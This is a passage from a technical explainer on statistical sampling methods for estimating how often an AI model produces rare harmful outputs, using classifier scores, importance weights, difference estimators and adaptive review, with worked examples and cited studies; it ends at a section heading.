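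The gain also depends on the classifier, mostly on how many harmful outputs it misses. Suppose a better classifier moved 126 of the 140 harmful outputs in the low band to the high band, with the band sizes unchanged. The best split would then be about 416, 975 and 609, the standard error would be 0.026 percentage points, and the gain over uniform sampling would rise from 2.7-fold to 7.4-fold. Suppose instead that the classifier improved only at the top of its range, and could pick out 1,000 prompts that produced all 500 of the high band's harmful outputs. Half of the flagged outputs would then be harmful instead of one in twenty, which would be a large improvement for a filter, but the gain for estimating the rate would rise only to 3.3-fold.

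### When the rate in each band is unknown

Neyman allocation requires the rates pₕ, which the developer is trying to estimate. One substitute is the classifier's probability of harm. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) found that using a model's probabilities without adjustment can lead to overconfidence, particularly when they are very low or very high. It replaced them with an adjusted estimate before sampling. For rare harms, the very low probabilities matter most because they determine the largest weights.

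The developer can also run a pilot, reviewing a few outputs from each band to estimate the standard deviations for the formula. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes how this can fail in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. If all the pilot outcomes in one group are the same, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the group receives no further observations. This would usually happen in the low band of the example pool, where a pilot of 200 reviews finds no harmful output 97% of the time. The formula would then assign the low band no more reviews, although it contributes more to the uncertainty than the other two bands combined.

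Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can give a less precise final estimate than an even split, however large the main study is. They warn against using it for outcomes with high kurtosis, a measure of how much rare extreme values dominate the variance. A rare harm, as a yes-or-no outcome with a small rate p, has a kurtosis of about 1/p, which is over 6,000 in the low band, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

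Yamin's remedy uses the pilot only to rule out values of each group's standard deviation. The method finds the range of values consistent with the pilot for each group, then picks the split whose worst excess variance over those ranges is smallest. With two groups, this amounts to putting the midpoint of each range into Neyman's formula. A group with no variation in the pilot still has a range that extends above zero, so it still gets some observations. In simulations based on four field experiments, with pilots of 30 observations, the plug-in method had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings. The average loss of Yamin's rule never exceeded that of an even split by more than 0.09 percentage points.

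*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses a simpler correction, adding one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each band's pilot results. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs per band in a pilot on the example pool and find ten harmful outputs in the high band, one in the middle and none in the low. With the imaginary items included, the formula would assign about 61 of 2,000 reviews to the high band, 240 to the middle and 1,699 to the low. This is too many for the low band, but the standard error would be 0.054 percentage points, well below that of uniform sampling.

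Wei and colleagues tested their method on 1.7 million news comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. They used a language model's scores to form the bands and measured how many labels it took to estimate a 4.1% rate to within a fifth of its value. Depending on the settings, the method saved between none and about half of the labels that random sampling needed. More bands always helped when they knew the true rate in each band, but too many bands wasted labels when they had to use pilots. For rarer kinds of toxicity, extra bands didn't help because each had too few labels to estimate its standard deviation. They recommend bands with equal numbers of items. In the example pool, three equal bands would put the 10,000 riskiest prompts in the same band as about 323,000 others, so a developer estimating a rate of 0.1% would want at least one much smaller band at the top.

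### Floors, mixing and softer scores

The most damaging mistake in all these plans is to give a harmful prompt almost no chance of selection. The most direct safeguard is a floor, a minimum inclusion probability for every prompt. In the last section, one harmful prompt with an inclusion probability of one in a million added a standard error of 0.1 percentage points by itself. With a floor of one in 5,000, it would add 0.007 percentage points.

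Mixing with uniform sampling sets a floor automatically. The developer reserves a share λ of the budget for uniform sampling and lets the scores decide the rest, so that

πᵢ = (1 − λ) × (score-based probability) + λn/N.

If a fraction λ of the review budget is sampled uniformly, every prompt has at least λ times the chance of selection it would have under fully uniform sampling. No weight can therefore exceed N/(λn), and the variance can't be more than about 1/λ times that of uniform sampling, however bad the scores are. With half the budget sampled uniformly, the variance can at most roughly double. The estimator must use the combined selection probability for every reviewed prompt, whichever part of the plan selected it.

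The third safeguard is softening, in which the developer brings the score-based probabilities closer together by raising them to a power below 1 and rescaling them to fit the budget. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, treat mixing and softening as two ways to move from a score-based plan to a uniform one. The table shows both applied to the split of 1,400, 500 and 100.

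| Plan | High | Middle | Low | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 1,400 | 500 | 100 | 0.115 |
| 10% uniform | 1,262 | 468 | 270 | 0.073 |
| 50% uniform | 710 | 340 | 950 | 0.048 |
| Square root of the original probabilities | 375 | 673 | 952 | 0.044 |
| Best split | 228 | 595 | 1,176 | 0.043 |

Either safeguard repairs most of the damage and adds little error if the original plan was good. For example, mixing the best split half and half with uniform sampling raises the standard error from 0.043 to 0.045. Softening works especially well here because the original split was too aggressive across all three bands. But unlike mixing, it sets no firm lower limit on selection probabilities, so a prompt with a score near zero can still have a very large weight.

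An exponent can also correct the scores themselves. If πᵢ is proportional to pᵢ raised to the power α, the sum that determines the variance is (Σ pᵢ^α)(Σ pᵢ^(1−α))/n. Swapping α and 1 − α doesn't change this sum, so exponents of 0 and 1 are equally good. The best exponent is 0.5. In the example pool, exponents of 0.25 and 0.75 both give a standard error of 0.049 percentage points. The error grows fast above 1, and an exponent of 1.5 gives 0.22 percentage points, three times the error of uniform sampling. These figures assume that the scores are correct probabilities. The best exponent is lower than 0.5 if the classifier exaggerates differences in risk and higher if it understates them.

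Li and colleagues tested their method on a survey of opinions about a presidential candidate. Their estimator also includes the classifier's predictions, and its best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error, which is √pᵢ if the prediction is zero for every prompt. When they trained the classifier on little data, score-based sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and selection probabilities between the two were more precise than either. Softening worked better than mixing on this data. They chose how far to move towards uniform sampling by fitting a model of the classifier's errors to an initial batch of labels and allowing for that model being wrong.

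The gain from score-based sampling varies between tasks. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) estimated the error rates of six classifiers, using selection probabilities proportional to a power of a score. The case closest to a rare-harm problem was a proprietary dataset of 342,035 items with an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 labels, the mean squared error there was about a quarter of that from random sampling. On handwritten digits, with an error rate of 1% and an exponent of 0.25, the mean squared error was about an eighth of that from random sampling. There was almost no gain on credit defaults, and score-based sampling did slightly worse than random sampling on a small breast cancer dataset.

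Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also combined the two approaches by dividing the items into bands, assigning labels in proportion to band size and using the scores only within each band. This turned the loss on the breast cancer data into a gain. On the proprietary data, the error with 500 labels fell to about a sixth of the error from random sampling, but with 2,500 labels the bands no longer helped. They chose proportional allocation because they considered Neyman's formula infeasible without labels from each band.

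Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for bands when they estimated language models' scores on question-answering benchmarks. Setting weights separately for each question did worse than uniform sampling, because a few questions that the cheaper guide model wrongly rated as easy dominated the estimate. With five bands and a version of Neyman allocation, they needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling. As a safeguard, they added 0.75 to each band's estimated standard deviation. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, so this offset keeps the number of labels per band fairly close to proportional to band size. In the example pool, it would give about 25, 190 and 1,785 reviews and reduce the variance by only 14%. An offset for rare harms would have to be far smaller. Benchmarks have less to gain from uneven allocation, since wrong answers are common and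 the standard deviations don't differ much between bands.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

A developer with a very safe model may have too few harmful outputs to train a useful classifier. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had this problem in 2018 with two simulated agents, one that drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and another that controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After training for about 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, so testing it would have produced hardly any failures to learn from.

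They trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. Its inputs were the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related situations. The predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the selection probabilities unchanged.

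To estimate the failure rate, they drew a random starting condition and accepted it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted chance of failure. If they rejected it, they drew another. They ran the agent on each accepted start and divided the outcome by the acceptance probability. They then multiplied the average result by the average acceptance probability over many random starts. Computing that second average took little compute because it didn't require running the agent. They left the exponent on the predicted chance of failure adjustable in case the predictor was wrong.

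The paper reports two kinds of saving:

| Task | Agent | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. For the failure rate, the table gives the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The method reduces the number of episodes much less for estimation because a search can stop at the first failure, in whatever situation is easiest to predict, but an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

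Uesato and colleagues took their improved estimates as evidence that their predictor had not badly underrated any important kind of failure, since that would have made the variance extremely large. They could check this because they had measured the true rates with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A developer with 2,000 expert reviews cannot make the same check. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some failures, an estimate from a limited sample will often be too low.

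One suggested safeguard is to run random testing alongside the guided method and use the random estimate if it finds at least several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. But choosing between the estimates after seeing the results introduces a bias, because the random estimate is more likely to be used when it happens to be high. Drawing half the sample uniformly at random gives a similar worst-case guarantee and keeps the estimate unbiased.

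More efficient testing can also change which model a developer picks. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Angell and colleagues apply a related idea to language models, but sample outputs for a given prompt instead of choosing prompts. They alter a model's internal activations so that it answers harmfully more often, generate outputs from the altered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They also mix the altered model with the original so that they can sample any output the original could produce. The method matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs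 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It estimates the regeneration chance qᵢ for one prompt, with an automatic judge deciding what counts as harmful, but doesn't identify which of a million saved outputs a developer should send to experts.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi and colleagues describe a score-based sampling system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. Because the system measures content that users post, its results are evidence about the sampling method, not about how often models cause harm.

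Each day, every item that received at least one view gets the sampling weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε),

where Cⱼ is the number of views, sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and ε is a small positive floor. The draw probability is wⱼ divided by the sum of all the weights. (These sampling weights raise an item's chance of selection, while the weights in the estimator correct for it.) With both exponents at zero, every item has the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1. Because Pinterest's target is a share of views, the square-root argument also leads to an exponent of 1 for Cⱼ, although it gives 0.5 for a score that is a true probability of violation. Items without a score receive the day's median score, so new content stays in the sample.

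To draw the sample, the system gives each item j a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/wⱼ, where wⱼ is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. This takes one pass through the data and doesn't require storing the whole population. The exact inclusion probabilities are hard to compute, so the system approximates them. A language model then labels the sampled items but makes some errors.

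In a year of production data, adding the risk scores to view-based sampling raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Pinterest doesn't publish the underlying rates or say how much narrower the intervals became. We can't infer the narrowing from the increase in violations found, because in the example pool the split of 1,400, 500 and 100 yields 36 times as many harmful outputs as uniform sampling but a worse estimate.

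Dobi and colleagues report interval widths for a simulation with 300,000 items, a violation rate of 0.5% and 10,000 draws per sample. Raising the score exponent from 0, which ignores the scores, to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46% and increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. With an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with an exponent of 1 and about 1.6 times as wide as with an exponent of 0.

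The best exponent was well above 0.5 because the simulated scores are not probabilities. Under the published settings, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.5% chance of violation and a score of 0.8 to about 72%. The square-root rule, applied to those probabilities, would make the second item 12 times as likely to be selected as the first, but an exponent of 1 applied to the raw scores makes it only 1.6 times as likely. A developer who copies an exponent from another system without checking what the scores mean could set it too high or too low.

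The failure at an exponent of 4 comes largely from harmless items. Pinterest uses a ratio estimator, which divides by an estimate of total views, and a few harmless items with scores near zero carried enormous weights in that estimate. The floor of one in a million was too low to prevent this. A rough calculation from the same settings suggests that if the estimator had used the known total instead, the interval at an exponent of 4 would have been about half as wide as at an exponent of 1. That result depends on violating items almost never having very low scores in the simulation. If a real classifier gave some violations scores near zero, those items would carry enormous weights in the numerator.

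For a new policy area, the authors recommend running exponents of 0 and 1 side by side for a few days, then using the smallest exponent that finds enough violations. They also monitor the effective sample size that Leslie Kish proposed in 1965, which is the square of the sum of the estimator's weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the simulation, it fell to 43% of the number of draws with an exponent of 1, 8% with 2 and about 1% with 4. It helps detect extreme weights but is a poor measure of precision for rare harms, because it ignores which items are violations. With an exponent of 1, it suggests that more than half the sample was lost, but the interval actually narrowed as much as it would have with more than three times as many draws.

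In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues kept the violations fixed and made the classifier's scores worse at separating them from other items. The interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. Kish's measure barely changed, while the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in the sample. Whenever it updates the score model, it computes the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error.

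## Adding the classifier's predictions to the estimate

The plans described so far use the classifier's scores only to choose which outputs experts review. The developer can also use the scores in the estimate itself by converting each one into a prediction fᵢ, usually between 0 and 1, of whether output i is harmful. The average prediction over the pool is a rough estimate of the harmful-output rate. This estimate will be wrong if the classifier is wrong, but the reviewed outputs show by how much.

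### The difference estimator

The *difference estimator* takes the average prediction and adds a weighted correction:

p̂_D = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ,

where the first sum runs over the whole pool and the second over the reviewed prompts.

The estimator is unbiased for any set of predictions that doesn't depend on which prompts the reviewers see. The average prediction, (1/N) Σ fᵢ, is then the same in every sample. The correction is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average error yᵢ − fᵢ, so over all possible samples it averages (1/N) Σ yᵢ − (1/N) Σ fᵢ. Adding the two gives (1/N) Σ yᵢ, which is p. A classifier trained on the reviewed outputs violates this condition and could memorise their labels. The correction would then be close to zero, and the classifier's errors on all the other prompts would stay in the estimate.

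The same substitution gives the variance. Under Poisson sampling it is

(1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ,

so it depends on the prediction errors instead of the outcomes. In the earlier pool of four prompts, where y = (1, 0, 0, 1), suppose the predictions are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Their average is 0.425, which is too low. The corrected estimate averages exactly 0.5, and its standard error is 0.13, compared with 0.33 for Horvitz–Thompson. Every possible sample gives an estimate between 0.30 and 0.71, whereas the Horvitz–Thompson estimates ran from 0 to 0.94.

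Three fields arrived at this formula separately. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, trace it to a 1976 paper on survey sampling by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, and to a 1994 paper on missing data by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. The formula is called the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator in causal inference, where the missing data are the outcomes people would have had under a treatment they didn't receive. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it again in machine learning, as a way to combine a large set of model predictions with a small set of human labels.

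Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, complains that machine-learning researchers have not fully acknowledged this history, although *Prediction-Powered Inference* does say that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. The one real difference between the traditions is that prediction-powered inference usually treats the pool as a random draw from a larger distribution and estimates the rate in that distribution. For the example pool, this would add a standard error of only 0.003 percentage points, to be combined with the 0.043 from reviewing 2,000 prompts under the best split.

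The 2023 method assumed that every item had the same chance of being labelled. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) combined the predictions with unequal selection probabilities, which gives the formula above. They tested it on a survey that asked Americans whether they approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election. Their method needed over 85% fewer labels than uniform sampling without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than uniform sampling with them. The predictions alone had therefore saved about 80% of the labels, and choosing whom to ask saved little more. For rare harms, choosing which prompts to label saves more than the predictions do.

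### Why predictions save little when harm is rare

Suppose the predictions are calibrated, meaning that among prompts with prediction f, a share f have harmful outputs. Without predictions, such a prompt contributes to the variance in proportion to f. With them, the squared error is (1 − f)² for the harmful outputs and f² for the harmless ones, which averages

f(1 − f)² + (1 − f)f² = f(1 − f).

The prediction therefore removes a fraction f of the prompt's contribution to the variance. In the example pool, f is 5% in the high band, 0.4% in the middle band, and 0.016% in the low band, which contributes most of the variance. Under the best split of 2,000 reviews, the prediction reduces the total variance by 0.7%, about as much as 14 extra reviews would.

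If the developer fixes the number of reviews in each band and uses the same prediction for every prompt in a band, adding the predictions doesn't change the estimate, because the correction subtracts exactly what they added. Predictions can help a banded sample only if they differ between prompts in the same band.

A large reduction in variance requires a classifier that gives most harmful outputs predictions close to 1 and nearly everything else predictions close to 0. Suppose it could pick out 500 prompts in the high band, 450 of them with harmful outputs, and predicted 0.9 for each. Under uniform sampling, the difference estimator would then have 41% less variance than Horvitz–Thompson. But a developer with such a classifier would also sample according to its scores, and under the best selection probabilities the reduction is only 3.5%. Those 500 prompts would already have small weights,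 so they would contribute little to the error. Most of the error would come from harmful outputs that the classifier missed, and predictions near zero don't reduce it.

Poor predictions can make the estimate worse. If the true chance of harm is q and the prediction is f, the expected squared error is q − 2qf + f², compared with q for no prediction. Under Poisson sampling, a prediction therefore increases the estimate's variance if it exceeds twice the true chance, which can easily happen when harms are rare. A classifier that predicted 1% throughout the low band, where the true rate is 0.016%, would increase that band's variance by 62%. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* recommends the difference estimator only when the predictions are likely to be reasonably good.

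A common safeguard is to multiply the predictions by a number λ, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. The predictions have no effect at λ = 0 and full effect at λ = 1. For a uniform sample, the best λ is the covariance of outcomes and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. Machine-learning researchers call this version PPI++, and Mozer points out that it is also an old survey method, the generalised regression estimator. The developer has to estimate λ from the reviews, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) observes that theory for estimators of this kind often covers only large samples. Two thousand reviews is a large sample, but it contains only about 14 harmful outputs, which is little data for estimating λ.

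With calibrated predictions, the best selection probabilities are proportional to √(f(1 − f)), which for rare harms is almost the same as the square-root rule in the last section. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler measure of uncertainty, twice the smaller of f and 1 − f. When f is small, this makes selection proportional to f itself, which is no better than ignoring the scores. They avoid most of this loss of precision by mixing the resulting probabilities with uniform sampling. In the example pool, an equal mix, the default in their experiments with a continually updated model, gives a standard error of 0.045 percentage points, compared with 0.071 without mixing.

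### Fixing the number of reviews

The number of reviews varies under Poisson sampling, which makes it harder to keep to a fixed budget and can also add to the error. If the predictions are too high on average, each additional review tends to lower the estimate, so the estimate depends on how many reviews the random draw produced.

*Conditional Poisson sampling* removes this source of error. In the simplest version, the developer draws Poisson samples until one contains exactly n prompts and discards the others. But discarding samples changes the inclusion probabilities. In the pool of four, the intended probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 2. If the developer keeps only samples of two prompts, the probabilities become 0.857 for the first prompt and 0.381 for each of the others. To restore the intended values, the developer must lower the first prompt's probability in the underlying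 draws to 0.727. The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate then falls from 0.109 to 0.089.

For larger pools, Skalnes and Oberst use a 1994 algorithm to find the adjusted probabilities, and a faster procedure that draws a sample of the right size without discarding any samples. They prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than with Poisson sampling at the same inclusion probabilities. The reduction in variance depends on a weighted average of the prediction errors, which gives more weight to prompts that are less likely to be selected. If this average is zero, the two methods are equally precise.

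Their experiments compared both methods with uniform samples of fixed size. All the estimates in the table below used predictions. Negative figures mean that conditional Poisson sampling had the lower root mean squared error.

| Quantity estimated | Bias of the predictor | Compared with Poisson | Compared with uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mean, biased predictor | One unit too high | −30% | No clear difference |
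| Approval of Biden, distorted predictor | +35% | −16% | −11% |
| Approval of Trump, distorted predictor | +115% | −13% | +86% |
| Mean income in Alabama, predictor trained in California | +29% | −3% | −15% |
| Approval of Biden, original predictor | −1% | No clear difference | −9% |

The simulated case used equal selection probabilities, so conditional Poisson sampling was the same as uniform sampling. In the two distorted cases, Skalnes and Oberst added 3 to the log-odds of every prediction, which turns a prediction of 50% into 95% and one of 5% into 51%. The method then selected few of the people whose answers were hardest to predict and many of those whose answers had been easy to predict. For Trump, the error was 86% higher than with uniform sampling, even with a fixed sample size, because the selection probabilities were badly chosen.

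Fixing the number of reviews adds little precision when a developer measures rare harms without predictions. With a uniform inclusion probability of 0.002 and a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, fixing the number reduces the variance by 0.1%. If the estimator also uses a prediction of 0.02 for every prompt, twenty times the true rate, the reduction is about 26%. This larger reduction only removes the variance that the bad prediction added, because with a fixed sample size the variance is the same with or without that prediction.

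The main reason to fix the number of reviews is therefore the budget. Skalnes and Oberst's procedure needs a table with one entry for each combination of prompt and review, which would take about 16 gigabytes for the example pool. Drawing a set number of prompts from each score band also fixes the number of reviews, but it needs no table and removes the effect of any prediction error that is constant within a band.

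### When the cheap rater is not free

The calculations so far treat scoring the pool as free. That is reasonable for a small classifier, but less so for a large language model that reasons at length about each output. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) work out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. They assume an unlimited supply of items, so the evaluator chooses how many to give the cheap rater and how many of those to also give the expensive one.

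If every item has the same chance of expensive review, the best share to review is

√[(c_g/c_h) × MSE/(V − MSE)],

where c_g and c_h are the costs of a cheap and an expensive rating, V is the variance of the expensive ratings and MSE is the cheap rater's mean squared error. If the MSE is more than c_h/(c_h + c_g) of V, the cheap rater is not worth using, and the whole budget should go to expensive ratings.

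If prompts arrive in the same proportions as in the example pool, and the cheap rater predicts the true rate for each prompt's band, its MSE is 97.5% of V. When every prompt has the same chance of review, the cheap rater is worth using only if it costs less than 2.6% as much as an expert review. If it costs a ten-thousandth as much, experts review 6% of the scored prompts under the formula, and the variance is 2.2% lower than if the developer spent the whole budget on random expert reviews. If the chance of review can depend on the score, the same rater reduces the variance by 63% for the same money, so nearly all of its value comes from choosing which prompts to review.

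Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive that score-based rule. It applies the square-root rule to the cheap rater's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which every item gets an expensive rating. They tested it by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's on Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between models. The expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small fine-tuned model, Gemma-3 4B. To reach a root mean squared error of 0.05, their method needed about 40% of the budget required by expensive ratings alone. When the data included only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%.

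The rule's parameters for those results came from comparisons between other models. The improvements were smaller when the parameters had to be estimated from 200 fully labelled examples. A developer measuring a 0.1% rate would also have the problem with pilots described in the last section. A set of 200 random reviews contains no harmful output 82% of the time, and the formula for equal chances of review would then send every prompt to an expert. Parameters from an earlier model version that failed more often would be a better starting point.

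### Estimates that rest on the classifier alone

The difference estimator's correction applies only to the outputs from which the developer drew the reviewed sample. To save reviews, a developer comparing two model versions might combine the reviews of both and apply the same average correction to each. Mozer shows that this introduces a bias equal to the difference between the two versions' average prediction errors, and that more reviews do not reduce it. Suppose the classifier predicts an average of 0.1% for both versions, but the new version's true rate is 0.05%. The shared correction cancels out in the comparison, so the developer concludes that nothing has changed. Correcting each version separately avoids the bias.

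Some methods require no new reviews. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes them in two phases. In the calibration phase, the researcher labels a sample from one dataset and learns how the classifier's scores relate to the true labels. The researcher can use the scores to select this sample, for example through Neyman allocation. In the extrapolation phase, the researcher applies the classifier to a new dataset and infers the rate from the scores alone, assuming that some part of the relationship between scores and labels has stayed the same.

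The developer could assume that outputs with a given score are harmful as often as before, or that harmful and harmless outputs each have the same distribution of scores as before. These assumptions can give very different estimates. Suppose the developer calibrates on the example pool, and in a new pool the high band contains 2% of prompts instead of 1%. If 5% of high-band outputs are still harmful, and the rate in the rest of the pool is also unchanged, the overall rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.15%. If instead half of all harmful outputs still fall in the high band, along with the same small share of harmless ones, the overall rate has risen to 2.1%. The developer cannot determine which assumption is correct by collecting more scores.

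According to Wu and Resnick, it makes sense to assume fixed score distributions if the label shapes the text, as when a buyer who likes a product writes a favourable review. If the text determines the label, it is more natural to assume a fixed rate at each score, but even then the rate can change if different kinds of text start to receive the same score. A more accurate classifier makes the estimate less sensitive to a wrong assumption. Wu and Resnick labelled social media comments from August 2021 and extrapolated to each week of 2022, estimating that 12.93% of comments on news topics were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit.

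The assumption that each score has a fixed rate of harmful outputs is hard to defend for a new model version, because safety training is meant to reduce how often the model answers a given prompt harmfully. If the classifier scores only prompts, and the developer runs the old and new versions on the same prompts, the extrapolated rate will be identical for both, regardless of the training's effect. Scoring the outputs would help, but only with kinds of harm that the classifier recognises.

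Pinterest uses the same assumption to measure how experiments on its platform change what people see. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) divide scores into ten bands and estimate the share of target content in each from one sample labelled by a language model. They then reuse those shares for every experiment, multiplying each by the proportion of the experiment's views in that band. The company can monitor hundreds of experiments at once because none of them needs new labels.

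Xu and colleagues checked the method against freshly labelled samples in an experiment that filtered out high-scoring content in two categories. The score-based estimates showed drops of 1.03 and 0.49 percentage points, while the labelled samples showed drops of 0.70 and 0.31. They report that all the score-based estimates lie within the 95% intervals from the labelled samples, but one of them, 0.87%, is below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality, so the size of these gaps may not be accurate. Still, using the same score for the filter and the measurement could plausibly overstate the drop. Xu and colleagues warn that reusing enforcement signals for measurement risks "grading our own homework" and underestimating the true rate.

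The method also appears very precise. In another experiment, the labelled samples showed no significant change in prevalence (p-value about 0.31). The score-based estimates fell by around 4%, and because they were lower day after day, the p-value was close to zero. This is convincing evidence that the scores shifted, but it is evidence of a change in prevalence only if the rate within each band stayed the same.

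*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) treats a prediction-only average as untrustworthy and keeps a labelled sample to correct it. A labelled sample can also test whether the rates within bands have changed, but it detects changes much better in some bands than others. Under the best split of the example pool, reviewers would find about 11 harmful outputs in the high band at the old rate, so a large change there would be noticeable. In the low band they would find only 0.2 on average. If the low band's rate rose tenfold, the rate for the whole pool would more than double, but reviewers would still find no harmful outputs there about 16% of the time.

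## Updating the classifier while review is under way

Experts who review 2,000 outputs finish the first few hundred long before the last. A developer can use those early verdicts to improve the classifier, then use its improved scores to choose the remaining outputs. The developer draws a batch of prompts, sends the outputs for review, retrains the classifier on all the verdicts so far, and computes new draw probabilities for the next batch. These steps repeat until the budget runs out.

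The earlier proofs assumed that the developer fixed every selection probability before the first review. When the developer updates the classifier during review, later probabilities depend on what earlier reviews found. The estimate is still unbiased if the developer weights each outcome using the selection probability that applied when that prompt was drawn.

### Why the estimate stays unbiased

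Suppose the developer draws prompts with replacement, as for the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. Let dₜ(i) be the chance that draw t picks prompt i, given all earlier reviews. If draw t picks prompt i, it contributes yᵢ/(N dₜ(i)), and the estimate is the mean of the n contributions.

Just before draw t, the developer knows the earlier verdicts, and the dₜ(i) are fixed numbers that add up to 1. As in the Hansen–Hurwitz proof, the draw's expected contribution is p, whatever the earlier reviews found and however the developer used them. The contributions therefore each average p over all possible review histories, and so does their mean.

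Given all earlier draws, the difference between the next contribution and p averages zero. The running total of these differences is therefore a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value is its present value. The differences are also uncorrelated, because an earlier difference is already known when a later draw is made, and a known number times something that averages zero also averages zero. The variance of the estimate is thus the sum of the average variances of the separate draws, divided by n². Draws made with a poor early classifier keep their high variance, however much the classifier improves afterwards.

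Every harmful prompt needs a positive chance on every draw, so a floor on the probabilities has to apply in every round. The developer must also fix the number of draws in advance. If the developer instead drew uniformly from the example pool until reviewers found one harmful output, then reported one divided by the number of draws, the estimate would average 0.69%, about seven times the true rate.

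By the same reasoning, each batch gives an unbiased estimate, and the developer can combine these estimates using any weights chosen beforehand, including larger ones for later batches. Weights based on each batch's estimated variance can bias the combined estimate. If reviewers find no harmful outputs in a batch, its estimated variance is zero, so it would receive all the weight.

### Reweighting old draws with the final classifier

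Recomputing every weight with the final classifier after the last batch biases the estimate, because the final scores depend on the outcomes. This happens even though those scores should be the most accurate.

The four-prompt pool from the earlier sections, where the first and last prompts produce harmful outputs, illustrates the effect. The developer draws twice, and the first draw is uniform. If the first draw finds a harmful output, the retrained classifier gives that prompt a probability of 0.7 on the second draw and the others 0.1 each. If the output is harmless, its prompt gets 0.1 and the others 0.3 each.

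| Probability used in the weights | Average contribution, draw 1 | Average contribution, draw 2 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force at each draw | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Final, for both draws | 0.179 | 0.500 | 0.339 |
| Mean of the two rounds, for both draws | 0.263 | 0.528 | 0.396 |

If the first prompt drawn produces a harmful output, it should contribute 1/(4 × 0.25), or 1, because its probability of being drawn was 0.25 at the time. Using its final probability of 0.7 reduces that contribution to 1/(4 × 0.7), or 0.36. Harmless prompts gain weight, but they contribute zero at any weight, so they can't offset the reduction.

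The bias is this large because a single review changes the scores so much. In a big pool, the main danger is underweighting harmful outputs found in the low band. Under the best split of the example pool, each such output represents 765 prompts. If retraining on it moved its prompt to the high band, reweighting would reduce that number to 44.

The last row of the table uses the average probability over all rounds as a compromise. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, note that continually reweighting past draws may give more stable estimates. They chose not to do it because it takes more computation and breaks the martingale property, which their proofs need.

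### What the loop can gain in the example pool

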